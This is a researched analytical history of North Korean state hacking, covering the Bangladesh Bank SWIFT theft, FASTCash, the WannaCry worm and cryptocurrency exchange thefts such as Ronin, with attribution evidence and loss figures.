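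The attackers sent the New York Fed 35 orders to pay out about $951 million. Reuters later reported that the Fed first rejected all of them because they did not name the correspondent banks, and that the attackers corrected them and sent them again. Five went through, totaling $101 million.

The Fed stopped the other thirty orders by luck. The branch in Manila was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also part of the name of a shipping company under US sanctions over Iran. The match set off an alert, and Fed staff looked more closely and held back about $850 million. The fifth successful order sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the attackers had misspelled "Foundation" as "Fandation". According to press accounts, Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money on, asked Dhaka about the spelling. The FBI credits the receiving bank in Sri Lanka with stopping the payment. Both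 accounts may be right, since the receiving bank could have queried such a large sum with Deutsche Bank first.

That left $81 million, about 8.5% of what the thieves had asked for. Accomplices moved it through more bank accounts, a money transfer business and casino junkets, which are operators who bring in rich gamblers and handle their funds. The Philippines returned about $15 million, but in 2018 the FBI still counted most of the money as lost.

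Police in Dhaka blamed both the bank and SWIFT. One investigator told Reuters he had found no evidence that SWIFT warned the bank about its weaknesses before the theft (Fortune, 2016). That complaint was about advice and supervision, so it is compatible with the finding that nobody had broken into SWIFT's network.

### Tying the theft to North Korea

BAE's first analysis did not identify who was responsible. In May 2016 the company tied the theft to Lazarus because the tool that erased files matched one from earlier Lazarus attacks. The security company Anomali confirmed the match. The link still rested on a single piece of code, and Kaspersky Lab's *Lazarus Under the Hood* noted that many readers were satisfied with it but Kaspersky's own researchers wanted a stronger connection.

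The FBI's evidence, published two years later, includes much more than code. Some of the email accounts that sent malware to Bangladesh Bank had also been used in the Sony operation. NESTEGG required a password to install, and the last 21 characters of the one used at Bangladesh Bank matched those of a password that a foreign agency had found in a separate North Korean intrusion. Nobody had published either password. The password used at an African bank that was robbed was identical to the one used at Bangladesh Bank.

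A shared secret password is much harder to fake than shared code, but it shows only that the same people were behind several break-ins. The link from those people to North Korea depends on the foreign agency's judgment and on internet addresses. Shortly before forged SWIFT messages left a Vietnamese bank, someone used an account from a North Korean address to look up the bank and the identifying codes needed to route a payment from it. Group-IB, a Russian security firm, traced the control of bank malware through three layers of relays to two North Korean addresses, including that one. The FBI noted that Group-IB had not explained all its evidence. Even so, this is one of the better-supported attributions, because the shared password adds to the kind of evidence that tied the Sony attack to North Korea.

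### The other banks

FireEye attributed five thefts or attempted thefts to the group it called APT38: those at Tien Phong, Bangladesh Bank, Far Eastern, Bancomext and Banco de Chile. The table adds two others with weaker or less direct links to that group. Except for the African and Taiwanese transfers, the sums for these banks come from the banks' own statements and press reports. "Kept" means what the thieves still had after other banks returned money.

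| Bank | Date | Sought | Kept | Link to North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banco del Austro, Ecuador | January 2015 | about $12 million | most of it | unconfirmed |
| Tien Phong Bank, Vietnam | December 2015 | a little over $1 million | nothing | FireEye; FBI evidence on a bank that matches it |
| Bangladesh Bank | February 2016 | about $951 million | $81 million, less about $15 million returned | FBI, FireEye |
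| Unnamed African bank | 2016 | about $100 million | nothing | FBI |
| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | October 2017 | about $60 million | under $500,000, by the bank's estimate | FireEye |
| Bancomext, Mexico | January 2018 | about $110 million | nothing | FireEye |
| Banco de Chile | May 2018 | not known | about $10 million | FireEye |

North Korea's responsibility for the Ecuadorian theft is the most doubtful. FireEye described its insight into the theft as limited in *APT38* (2018), the full report behind the study by Fraser and colleagues, and noted only that APT38 had targeted other South American institutions. If North Korea did carry it out, it was APT38's first successful theft through SWIFT, and it happened in the same month as the first emails to Dhaka.

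The Vietnamese attempt failed, but it shows how closely the attackers studied each victim. A bank in Vietnam, which FireEye's list suggests was Tien Phong, used an outside company for its connection to SWIFT. The bank kept its messages as PDF files on that company's server, and employees read them with Foxit Reader. The attackers replaced this program with malware of the same name. When an employee opened a record of a forged transfer, the malware altered the document and then passed it to the real Foxit Reader, so the employee saw nothing odd. This method would not have worked in Dhaka, where confirmations were printed.

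At the African bank the attackers again disabled the software's check on database changes, this time in the file on disk instead of in memory. They searched the message database with the same commands as in Dhaka, apart from the bank codes and transaction numbers. They transferred about $100 million to several Asian countries, more than they kept from Bangladesh, but the receiving banks returned it at the African bank's request.

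The Taiwanese theft was similar. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Far Eastern International Bank*, the thieves sent $60 million to accounts in the United States, Cambodia and Sri Lanka, but the bank recovered nearly all of it.

In Poland the group tried to reach many banks at once by infecting a website that bank employees were likely to visit, a method known as a watering hole. From October 2016 to February 2017, the website of Poland's financial regulator sent malware only to visitors from a list of internet addresses the attackers had chosen, many of them belonging to banks. The group set up similar traps on the websites of a Mexican financial regulator and a South American bank. The FBI found no sign of stolen money in Poland, where investigators probably discovered the intrusion before the attackers could steal any.

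At Banco de Chile the thieves returned to the methods of 2013 and 2014, when the group wiped computers to punish or frighten its victims, but now used them to cover a robbery. A virus disabled thousands of the bank's computers, and the attackers sent their transfers while staff were dealing with it. Fraser and colleagues found that APT38 often destroyed its victims' machines after a theft to remove evidence and give the launderers time.

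### FASTCash

Another method did not involve SWIFT. When a customer uses a card at a cash machine, the machine sends a request to a computer at the bank, the switch application server, which checks the account and approves or refuses the withdrawal. In the attacks that the US government named FASTCash, the hackers got into this server and ran their own code on it. According to The Paypers, which reported on the American alert, the code intercepted requests and sent back false approvals that looked legitimate. The accounts behind the cards could be nearly empty, because approval no longer depended on the bank's records.

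Accomplices then drew cash from many machines at once, in more than 30 countries during one 2017 operation and in 23 during another in 2018. The attackers had used the method since at least 2016, according to The Hacker News (2018). Dark Reading's *US Warns About ATM Thefts Linked to North Korea's Hidden Cobra Group* reported that the group had stolen tens of millions of dollars this way, mainly from banks in Asia and Africa, and had not used the method against American banks. In *HIDDEN COBRA*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI expressed "high confidence" in its findings on the campaign. The public excerpts of the alert cite malware and other technical traces, but no evidence comparable to the linked email accounts in the Bangladesh case.

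FASTCash gave the group cash, which could not be recalled the way most of its SWIFT money had been. But each ATM holds only a certain amount, and the method needed dozens of teams in different countries to collect the cash, which probably limited how much the group could steal.

Some operations may have combined the two methods. In August 2018 thieves robbed Cosmos Bank in India using both forged cash withdrawals and forged SWIFT messages. FireEye thought the use of local helpers resembled APT38's methods, but would not attribute the theft to the group because FireEye had never seen it attack cash machines.

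### What FireEye found in 2018

In October 2018 FireEye distinguished the hackers who robbed banks from the rest of Lazarus and named them APT38. Fraser and colleagues counted more than 16 organisations that the group had broken into since 2014, in at least 13 countries (the full report says at least 11). They estimated that the group had tried to steal more than $1.1 billion and had stolen, conservatively, over $100 million.

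The group tried to steal $951 million from Bangladesh, about 86% of the $1.1 billion it sought in total, and the $81 million it took there makes up most of the confirmed takings. A chance match with a word on a sanctions list therefore affected the group's success rate more than anything it learned in four years.

Fraser and colleagues also reported that APT38 stayed in a victim's network for about 155 days on average, and in one case for almost two years. The intruders used this time to map the network, collect passwords and watch how staff handled payments. Insurance Journal's *North Korean Hackers Tried to Steal $1.1B over 4-Year Period* (2018) quoted a FireEye speaker who said this wait before stealing set the North Koreans apart.

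For comparison, FireEye's *M-Trends 2019* (2019) gave the worldwide median time before a victim detects an intruder as 101 days in one year and 78 in the next. This comparison slightly exaggerates APT38's patience, because the group's 155 days are a mean, and with only 16 or so victims, a single two-year stay can raise the mean a lot. The group was still patient, since it spent a year inside Bangladesh Bank.

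The group's methods of breaking in were less impressive, according to the study. The group relied on watering holes and on a known flaw in an out-of-date version of Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites. In a December 2015 post on a hacking forum, which FireEye reproduced from the FBI's evidence, a North Korean operator offered to buy a Word document that would silently infect a computer running the latest versions of Office and Windows. He seems to have had no such tool of his own at the time. Other units in North Korea's large program may have been better equipped, but his request is consistent with the absence of any known zero-day in the bank thefts.

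FireEye suspected that one team found ways into the banks and another stole the money. At one bank, a long gap separated the emails the FBI had traced from the activity around the theft, so a reconnaissance unit may have passed its access to the thieves. FireEye also allowed for a simpler explanation, that APT38 had erased its tracks so well that investigators could not connect the two stages.

FireEye pointed out that APT38's operations began in February 2014, eleven months after new UN sanctions restricted North Korea's bulk cash transfers and its access to foreign banks. The sanctions gave North Korea a reason to steal from banks, and the timing suggests that they motivated APT38, but this is only inferred from the two dates. North Korean hackers outside APT38 also went after money, including some who targeted cryptocurrency businesses.

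MITRE's *APT38*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, now lists targets in at least 38 countries and attributes the group to the RGB. Part of the increase over FireEye's count must come from later attacks, and part may come from earlier ones that banks had not disclosed.

### Charges, estimates and denials

Four weeks before FireEye published its study, the Justice Department made public two conspiracy charges against Park Jin Hyok, one for computer hacking and one for wire fraud. The complaint covered the Sony attack, the bank thefts and the WannaCry worm of 2017, and put the attempted losses at banks at "well over $1 billion". Park's employer, Chosun Expo, was a front company that the FBI linked to Lab 110, and Park had done ordinary programming for paying customers from its office in Dalian, China. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Park and the company, according to Insurance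 Journal's *U.S. Charges North Korean Hacker for WannaCry and Sony Cyber Attacks* (2018). A North Korean foreign ministry official replied that Park did not exist and that the charges were a smear.

In February 2021 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Park again, together with Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges 3 North Koreans in $1.3B Hacking of Banks, Sony, Others* (2021) put the total they had tried to steal at more than $1.3 billion in money and cryptocurrency. The new indictment named all three as members of RGB units, whereas the 2018 complaint had tied Park only to a front company with links to Lab 110. John Demers, the Justice Department's head of national security, called North Korea's operatives "the world's leading 21st century nation-state bank robbers" (U.S. Secret Service, 2021). None of the three has stood trial.

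The UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions on North Korea until 2024, gave a much higher figure. In August 2019 it estimated that the country had raised up to $2 billion by hacking banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and it was investigating at least 35 attacks in 17 countries. A North Korean state committee called this a fabrication.

The panel's figure is hard to reconcile with FireEye's confirmed total of about $100 million. Thefts from exchanges, which FireEye left out, explain some of the gap, and unreported bank thefts may explain more. But the panel relied on what governments told it and did not publish enough detail for anyone to add up the incidents. The table gives a better idea of the scale of the bank thefts. If North Korea was behind every theft listed, it tried to steal about $1.2 billion and kept around $90 million.

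### Why banks became harder to rob

SWIFT and the banks closed some of the gaps after the 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft. *Bangladesh Bank Robbers Compromised Global Financial System to Hide Their Tracks* (Nextgov, 2016) reports that SWIFT released a software update on 25 April to block the malware and warned its members to review their security. In 2017 SWIFT set mandatory security rules for the computers that members connect to the network and required each bank to report whether it followed them. World Informatix Cyber Security (2026), a firm that helped with the response in Dhaka, says that security standards became clearer and supervision closer in the years after the theft. The firm sells banks services that such standards call for, and it gives no count of the attacks the standards prevented.

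The pattern of thefts is only modest evidence that the new rules worked. Intruders still sent forged orders in Taiwan in 2017 and in Chile in 2018, both after the warning. No later bank theft came close in size to the one in Dhaka, but that one depended on a central bank with a large dollar account and very poor defences, and few such banks may have existed.

An older obstacle, the other banks that a SWIFT order has to pass through, probably mattered more. The attackers controlled the victim's computers and could delete its records and alter its printouts, but they controlled nothing at those other banks. Staff at any of them could query a spelling or an unusual sum, and the last bank could send the money back. The group tried to move the money before those banks could stop it by striking on weekends and holidays, opening accounts months ahead and wiping machines. This worked in part in Bangladesh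 and Chile and failed almost completely in Taiwan and Africa, and better malware would not have changed that. By 2017 North Korean hackers were also stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges, where transfers did not have to pass through a chain of banks.

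## 2017: the WannaCry ransomware worm

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers around the world and demanding payment in Bitcoin. It reached more computers than any earlier attack blamed on North Korea. Yet victims paid only about $140,000, and the component that did most of the harm came from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

WannaCry was both ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, and a worm, which copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone having to open a file.

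### The leak from the NSA

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The NSA built one, called EternalBlue, for a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. The agency kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for several years so that it could use it.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then got hold of NSA tools. On 8 January 2017 it offered to auction files that the NSA knew included the SMB exploit, according to emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), a blog post on the American investigation. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in mid-April. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the US military having some Tomahawk missiles stolen, according to KSL's *Trump administration blames NKorea for big ransomware attack*.

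EternalBlue was therefore no longer a zero-day by the time criminals could use it. Computers with the March update were safe, but many did not have it.

RiskSense, an American security company, took the NSA's exploit apart and published its own version so that testers could check whether their clients were vulnerable. The attackers therefore did not need to work from the NSA's code. BAE Systems found that WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May, probably used at least part of the code RiskSense had released on 9 May.

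### How the worm spread

The FBI affidavit in the Department of Justice complaint against Park Jin Hyok describes three versions of WannaCry. Version 0 appeared in February 2017 and Version 1 in March and April. Both could spread only inside a network the attackers had already entered, using passwords stolen there, and they hit few victims. Version 2, released on 12 May, was nearly identical except that it used the SMB exploit to spread.

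Once Version 2 was running on a computer, it read the machine's settings to find the addresses on the local network and tried each of them. It also tried random internet addresses. When one answered, it tried the neighbouring addresses too, since they might belong to the same organisation. It infected any vulnerable machine it found, and that machine began the same search.

American officials received the first reports of the worm from Asia and the Pacific, then from Europe. Estimates of the total number of computers affected differ. Britain's National Audit Office counted more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries in its *Investigation* (2017), while the Foreign Office (2017) gave 300,000 in 150 countries. The lower figure may be an earlier count.

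### The National Health Service on 12 May

The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which the attackers had not singled out. Its hospitals began reporting problems late that Friday morning, and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. According to the National Audit Office, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not locked out but still had problems, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

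Staff went back to pen and paper, and some passed information over WhatsApp on their own phones because email was down. Five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,000. At least 139 people with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, although nobody collected figures on how many ambulances had to go elsewhere.

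All the infected organisations had left the flaw open. Most of their affected machines ran Windows 7, for which the March fix was available, and the central NHS technology body had sent warnings on 17 March and 28 April. Windows XP machines had no fix at the time, but they were a minority of cases. Firewalls set to block outside connections would have protected even unpatched networks. Inspectors had assessed the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

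That evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the outbreak. Before locking a computer's files, WannaCry tried to contact a long web address that nobody owned. Hutchins registered the address, and after that new copies of the worm shut down without encrypting anything. This did nothing for computers already locked, which may explain why 29 of the 34 locked-out trusts were in two regions the worm had reached early in the day.

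The purpose of the check is unclear. Malware authors sometimes include such tests to detect analysts' machines, which often answer any request a program makes. If that was the aim, registering the address caused the check to misidentify any computer that could reach it as an analyst's machine.

### Large damage, small ransom

The White House said the attack "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017), and the highest estimates reach $4 billion. These figures are rough because many victims never added up their losses. The NHS had not calculated its losses when the auditors reported five months after the attack.

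The attackers' income is much easier to measure than the damage, because the payments are recorded on a public ledger. By early August, about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000, an average of about $420. Fewer than one in 600 infected computers produced a payment. Even if the damage was only $1 billion, it was about 7,000 times what the attackers collected.

WannaCry's design made it hard to collect more ransom because it had no automatic way to match a payment with the key for the payer's computer. The decryption program worked with the right key, but victims first had to contact the attackers and prove they had paid. A few people seem to have recovered their files this way. Most who paid got nothing, and others stopped paying as word spread.

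This arrangement might have been tolerable for Versions 0 and 1, which had few victims, but it could not work for hundreds of thousands of computers. The attackers seem to have added a powerful means of spreading to a ransom operation that could handle only a few victims.

On 3 August the attackers moved the ransom money out of the original Bitcoin accounts and converted it through currency exchanges into Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom.

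### The evidence for North Korean authorship

The FBI argues first that the same people wrote all three versions of WannaCry, then that those people were the hackers behind the Sony and bank attacks.

The evidence linking the three versions is strong. Most of their components were the same in form and function, and investigators found no sign that the source code (the text a programmer writes, which is then converted into a working program) of Versions 0 and 1 was public before May. Rebuilding a program from a captured copy leaves it noticeably different, so whoever made Version 2 very likely had the original source code. The ransom notes for Versions 1 and 2 both listed "Messi" as their author, and whoever collected the ransoms from those two versions used the same uncommon release of an anonymous browser.

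For the second step, the FBI relied most on a table of 75 codes in Version 0 that helped the malware disguise its traffic as TLS. Investigators had found the same table in malware recovered from Sony and two Asian banks. A forger with a sample of that malware could have copied the table, so it would be weak evidence alone. Other links make forgery less plausible. Symantec found two variants of malware related to the Sony attack on the network of Version 0's first known victim. Malware that spread Version 1 received commands from a hijacked computer in Saudi Arabia. In August 2015, someone had used the same computer to open the email account that sent false job applications to Bangladeshi banks.

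The FBI also found that someone using a North Korean internet address visited the RiskSense researcher's blog on 23 and 26 April and again on 10, 11 and 12 May. The visits alone are weak evidence, because many security specialists were reading about EternalBlue that spring. But the FBI had already linked the address to accounts used against Sony, and the May visits began the day after the code was released on 9 May.

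Other clues deserve little weight. The computer that produced the ransom notes had Korean fonts and may have been set to UTC+9, South Korea's time zone, which North Korea had officially abandoned in August 2015. "Messi" also appeared in one of the group's email addresses, but Messi is one of the world's most famous footballers.

emptywheel criticised the affidavit for leaving out the Shadow Brokers' January auction and for saying so little about who they were. The omission makes the American government look less responsible for the leak, but it has no bearing on who wrote WannaCry.

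### The attributions of late 2017

Symantec tied WannaCry to Lazarus on 22 May, and in June the Washington Post reported that the NSA blamed North Korea. Governments took longer to blame it publicly. On 27 October Britain's security minister, Ben Wallace, told the BBC that his department was "as sure as possible" that North Korea was behind the attack, according to Digital Health's *Britain ‘as sure as possible’ that North Korea perpetrated WannaCry cyber-attack* (2017).

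The United States followed on 18 December, when Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, accused North Korea in the Wall Street Journal. At the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) the next morning, he said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed. The British government said it was "highly likely" that Lazarus was responsible. Australia's foreign minister went further in DFAT's *Australia attributes WannaCry ransomware to North Korea* (2017), confirming that North Korea had carried out the attack.

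The allies had studied the American analysis, so the six statements were not independent findings, although Australia also cited its own intelligence agencies. Bossert cited links to known North Korean tools, habits and infrastructure, but said he could not share some of the evidence. He also said American intelligence indicated that Kim Jong Un had ordered the attack, according to The Hill's *WH*, but the government has not published that intelligence. The affidavit, released nine months later, let outsiders check the technical case. North Korea dismissed the charges.

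### Money, havoc or haste

Britain and the United States both blamed North Korea but described its motive differently. The British government said WannaCry showed North Korea using hacking to get around sanctions, which implies that the aim was money. On the same day Bossert said the attack "was meant to cause havoc and destruction" and called the money "an ancillary side benefit". He argued that attackers who wanted a large income would have unlocked the computers of people who paid.

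Incompetence would explain the same fact, and several things suggest that the disruption was not deliberate. The group had had programs that destroy data since at least 2013, so it did not need to write decryption software to cause chaos. Versions 0 and 1 were also ransomware, and they spread too little to cause havoc. The worm also spread indiscriminately. Bossert himself said that it hit Russia and China badly, and North Korea had sent its own hackers to both countries for training. At the briefing, the journalist David Sanger pointed out that North Korea's attacks were usually more narrowly targeted.

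NotPetya, a destructive program released a month after WannaCry, is an example of disruption disguised as crime. Like WannaCry, it used EternalBlue and demanded a ransom, but its main targets were Ukraine's banks, energy companies and government. The Foreign Office blamed Russia and judged that the purpose was "principally to disrupt".

A premature release is also possible. The attackers had at most three days to use the code that RiskSense published on 9 May, and someone at the North Korean address was still visiting the researcher's blog on the day of the outbreak. The file data records 156 minutes of editing for Version 1's ransom note and four minutes for Version 2's, which suggests that the author barely changed the old note. This evidence suggests haste, but it does not show that the worm escaped by accident, since the attackers may have hurried to use the exploit before more people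 installed the fix.

The evidence best fits the view that WannaCry was a failed attempt to make money, released in a hurry. That would explain the earlier versions, the working decryption program, the unmanageable payment system and the easily triggered kill switch. The evidence for this motive is still much weaker than the evidence that North Korea wrote the worm.

### Harm and skill

WannaCry's three versions were nearly the same program, so comparing them shows how much the method of spreading mattered. WannaCry hit so few victims when it relied on the group's own method that hardly anyone noticed it. After the group switched to an exploit that the NSA had built and RiskSense had rewritten, the worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days. Almost all the difference in harm came from the borrowed exploit and from victims' failure to install the fix.

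Bossert described the tool as "cobbled together" from parts that the attackers "didn't entirely create themselves". ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, calling WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security could have prevented. A single capable professional might have assembled the worm from these parts in a few weeks, which would put it at about OC2 on RAND's scale. The NSA had done the far harder work of finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and keeping it secret for years.

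WannaCry shows some ability. Its developers followed foreign research closely, used new code within days, and improved their software between versions to make it harder for antivirus programs to detect. Those are the skills of quick imitators, and they matter because leaks, published research and, more recently, AI models keep making other people's tools available.

A borrowed exploit becomes less useful as defenders respond to it. Right after the attack, Microsoft issued a fix even for Windows XP, and by the evening of 14 May, 44% of England's family doctors' practices had installed the updates. The attackers could not repeat WannaCry at the same scale without another exploit as good as EternalBlue, and nothing in the 2017 attack suggests that they could make one.

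Later summaries tend to omit this distinction. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) lists WannaCry between the Bangladesh Bank and Bybit thefts in a record of more than a decade of heists and disruptive attacks. WannaCry belongs in a history of the harm North Korea has done, but it is weaker evidence of North Korean skill than the Bangladesh theft, in which the attackers had written the decisive malware themselves.

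## 2017 to 2024: thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges

While North Korean hackers were still forging payment orders at banks, some of them began to rob cryptocurrency exchanges. The UN Panel of Experts blames them for stealing about $7 million from Bithumb, a South Korean exchange, in February 2017. In March 2022 they stole about $620 million from one company in two transfers, and by 2024 they could trick a firm's staff into approving a theft.

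### Why exchanges were easier to rob than banks

Other banks had stopped or returned most of the money the hackers tried to steal through SWIFT. A cryptocurrency thief, however, has to get past only one company's defences, and nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer.

Exchanges also pool their customers' coins in a small number of accounts. Whoever can sign for one of these accounts can send its entire balance to a new address, which anyone can create in seconds for free. The bank thieves had needed accomplices to open accounts months in advance.

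North Korea turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, when its economy was getting worse and sanctions were tightening, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The companies holding cryptocurrency were young, and the industry was growing quickly without settled regulation or mature security. The UN panel judged cryptocurrency theft "low risk and high yield" because an attacker often needed little more than a laptop and an internet connection.

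The panel also thought that income from exchanges was harder to trace than income from banks and drew less government oversight, as BNN Bloomberg reported. The point about tracing is less true now, since firms such as Chainalysis follow stolen coins from address to address within hours. But finding the coins doesn't bring them back, which matters more to the thieves than being traced.

### Stolen keys, 2017 to 2020

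The early thefts varied greatly in size, and the evidence that North Korea carried them out varies almost as much.

| Exchange | Date | Loss | Basis for blaming North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bithumb, South Korea | February and July 2017 | about $7 million each time | resemblance to earlier attacks |
| Youbit, South Korea | April 2017 | $4.8 million | resemblance to earlier attacks |
| Youbit | December 2017 | 17% of its assets | resemblance to earlier attacks |
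| Coincheck, Japan | January 2018 | most of $571 million | private-sector research |
| Bithumb | June 2018 | $31 million | resemblance to earlier attacks |
| Bithumb | March 2019 | $20 million | resemblance to earlier attacks |
| Upbit, South Korea | 2019 | about $50 million | government attribution in 2024 |
| KuCoin | September 2020 | about $280 million | tracing of the stolen coins |

The second theft from Youbit forced it to close. For the South Korean cases, the UN Panel of Experts relied on similarities in tools, code and methods of entry. The hackers had used spear phishing (false messages written for a particular recipient) and watering holes, as they had in earlier attacks on South Korean security and defence targets. One government told the panel that North Korea mostly attacked South Korean exchanges from its own territory. That would be stronger evidence than reused code, but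 the panel did not publish the government's evidence.

The rising losses at Bithumb are poor evidence of the hackers' "increased capacity and determination", which the panel inferred from them. Bitcoin's price rose roughly sixfold between the first Bithumb theft and the third, while the value of the amount stolen rose less than fivefold, so the hackers could have made more money without getting any better. The fourth theft was also smaller than the third. The four break-ins in about two years are at least as much evidence of weak security at Bithumb as of the hackers' skill.

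The Coincheck theft matters most to any estimate of what North Korea earned in these years, but its attribution to North Korea is one of the weaker ones. In March 2019 the UN panel reported that North Korean hackers had broken into at least five Asian exchanges between January 2017 and September 2018 and caused losses of $571 million, most of them at Coincheck. According to CyberScoop, the panel cited private-sector research for the exchange thefts, whereas it could cite American criminal charges for the Bangladesh theft. Readers therefore have no official investigation of the exchange thefts to check. If somebody else robbed Coincheck, the known takings from exchanges in that period fall to tens of millions of dollars. North Korea plausibly robbed Coincheck, but nobody has made a public case for this comparable to the one for Sony or Bangladesh Bank.

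The attribution of the Upbit theft is firmer, though it came late. In August 2019 the panel recorded an attack on Upbit that May but gave no figure for losses. Thieves took about $50 million from the exchange later that year, and no government formally blamed North Korea until 2024. The *Joint Statement on Cryptocurrency Thefts by the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which the United States, Japan and South Korea issued, lists the theft among the 2024 attributions.

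KuCoin announced in September 2020 that thieves had obtained the private keys to its hot wallets. Chainalysis blamed Lazarus, mainly because of how the thieves laundered the coins, which is stronger evidence of who handled the money than of who broke in. Several issuers of the stolen tokens froze or replaced them, and KuCoin later reported recovering most of the value.

Coincheck, too, had kept the stolen coins in a hot wallet without multi-signature approval, so the thieves needed only one key. A stolen hot-wallet key was much less useful against exchanges that used cold wallets and multi-signature approval. To reach the larger balances, the hackers would have to compromise the people who approved transfers or the systems those people used.

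### Fake trading programs and fake recruiters

By 2018 North Korean hackers were also spreading AppleJeus, the American name for a family of cryptocurrency trading programs containing hidden malware. They offered the programs to individuals, exchanges and other financial companies. The lure was efficient because anyone who wanted such a program probably owned cryptocurrency or worked with it.

A later family of these programs, in use since at least 2020, got the name TraderTraitor from the US government. According to CISA's *TraderTraitor* (2022), a warning that the agency wrote with the FBI and the US Treasury, an attack went like this:

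1. The hackers sent large numbers of messages to employees of cryptocurrency companies, often system administrators and software developers, offering well-paid jobs.
2. They persuaded the recipient to download a program that claimed to track a portfolio or predict prices. It had a modern-looking website of its own. Two of the programs, TokenAIS and CryptAIS, promised trading with the help of AI.
3. Once installed, the program ran a function that looked like a check for updates but contacted the hackers' server.
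4. The server sent back encrypted malware together with the key to decrypt it. The program saved the result in a temporary folder, ran it and reported "Update Finished".
5. The malware, usually a version of a tool called Manuscrypt, let the hackers run commands on the computer. From there they looked for private keys and for other weaknesses in the company's network.

Because the malware arrived only in the fourth step, an antivirus scan of the original download would have found little that looked suspicious. The hackers' programs from 2020 fetched the malware unencrypted, but later ones encrypted it. Some of the Mac versions also carried valid Apple developer signatures, which Apple has since revoked. Still, the hackers had built the programs from open-source projects, and none of this required rare technical knowledge.

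The hackers sometimes finished their work within a week of getting in, whereas APT38 had stayed in a bank's network for about 155 days on average. The first figure covers only the fastest cases, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but a shorter stay makes sense. At a bank the hackers had to learn how staff wrote, checked and printed SWIFT messages, while at a badly run cryptocurrency firm they might only have needed to find the keys.

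The hackers used a fake job offer against a bank network before they made the method routine. In December 2018 they approached an employee of Redbanc, which connects Chile's banks, through LinkedIn. They held a full job interview over Skype, in Spanish, before asking the employee to download a file. This took far more effort per victim than the résumés they had emailed to Bangladesh Bank in 2015, and it required someone who could pass as a recruiter in a foreign language.

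Software engineers were good targets for this method. They often have access to important servers, and they run other people's code every day at work, so a request to try out a program doesn't seem odd to them.

### Ronin, March 2022

Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game *Axie Infinity*, ran a blockchain called Ronin for the game's players. To bring ether into the game, players sent it to a "bridge", which kept the ether on the Ethereum blockchain and gave them matching tokens on Ronin. When players withdrew, the bridge released their ether. The bridge therefore held all players' deposits in one place.

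A withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from at least five of its nine validators, computers each with its own private key. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, so an attacker who broke into the company would still need one more signature.

*Back to Building* (2022), Sky Mavis's account of the Ronin theft, traces it to one employee who fell for a spear-phishing message on a social platform. The news site The Block later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the employee was a senior engineer. Supposed recruiters had taken him through several interviews and then sent him a generous job offer in a document that contained spyware. Sky Mavis has confirmed only the phishing, but the other details match what the US agencies described that April.

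*Four keys.* From the employee's access the hackers worked their way through Sky Mavis's systems to the company's four validators.

The fifth key came from an old arrangement with the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that governs part of the game and ran one of the other validators. In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO for help. The Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf so that players could make transactions free of charge. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the hackers discovered that the server that had handled the free transactions could still obtain the Axie DAO's signature.

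On 23 March the hackers used the five signatures to forge two withdrawals, taking 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar. Estimates of the total range from about $600 million to $625 million, partly because the price of ether changed daily.

Sky Mavis did not notice the theft for six days, until a user complained on 29 March that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals from the bridge. Its first public notice, Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), appeared the same day.

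By then anyone could look up the hackers' address and see that it still held most of the coins. In early April more than 170,000 ether remained there, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers 'Made Some Trade-offs' That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. Sky Mavis had to raise $150 million from investors led by Binance to help repay its users, and the bridge stayed shut until 28 June.

The message got the hackers into one account, but the rest of the attack depended on Sky Mavis's decisions. The company understated its part when it first described the attack as socially engineered "rather than a technical flaw". It held four of the nine keys, left a permission open for three months after it was no longer needed, and did not monitor its largest store of money. It had set the threshold at five signatures because some validators lagged behind the others. After the theft it raised the threshold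 to eight, which the hackers' five signatures would not have met.

The hackers still had to find the forgotten permission, and that is the most impressive thing they are known to have done at Ronin. They had to understand how this particular company had arranged its approvals and see a way through that its own engineers had overlooked, whereas they could have read elsewhere about a flaw in widely used software. Similarly, The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* reported that Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, commenting after the Binance theft, considered the group expert at working out how a firm's systems and staff approve transfers.

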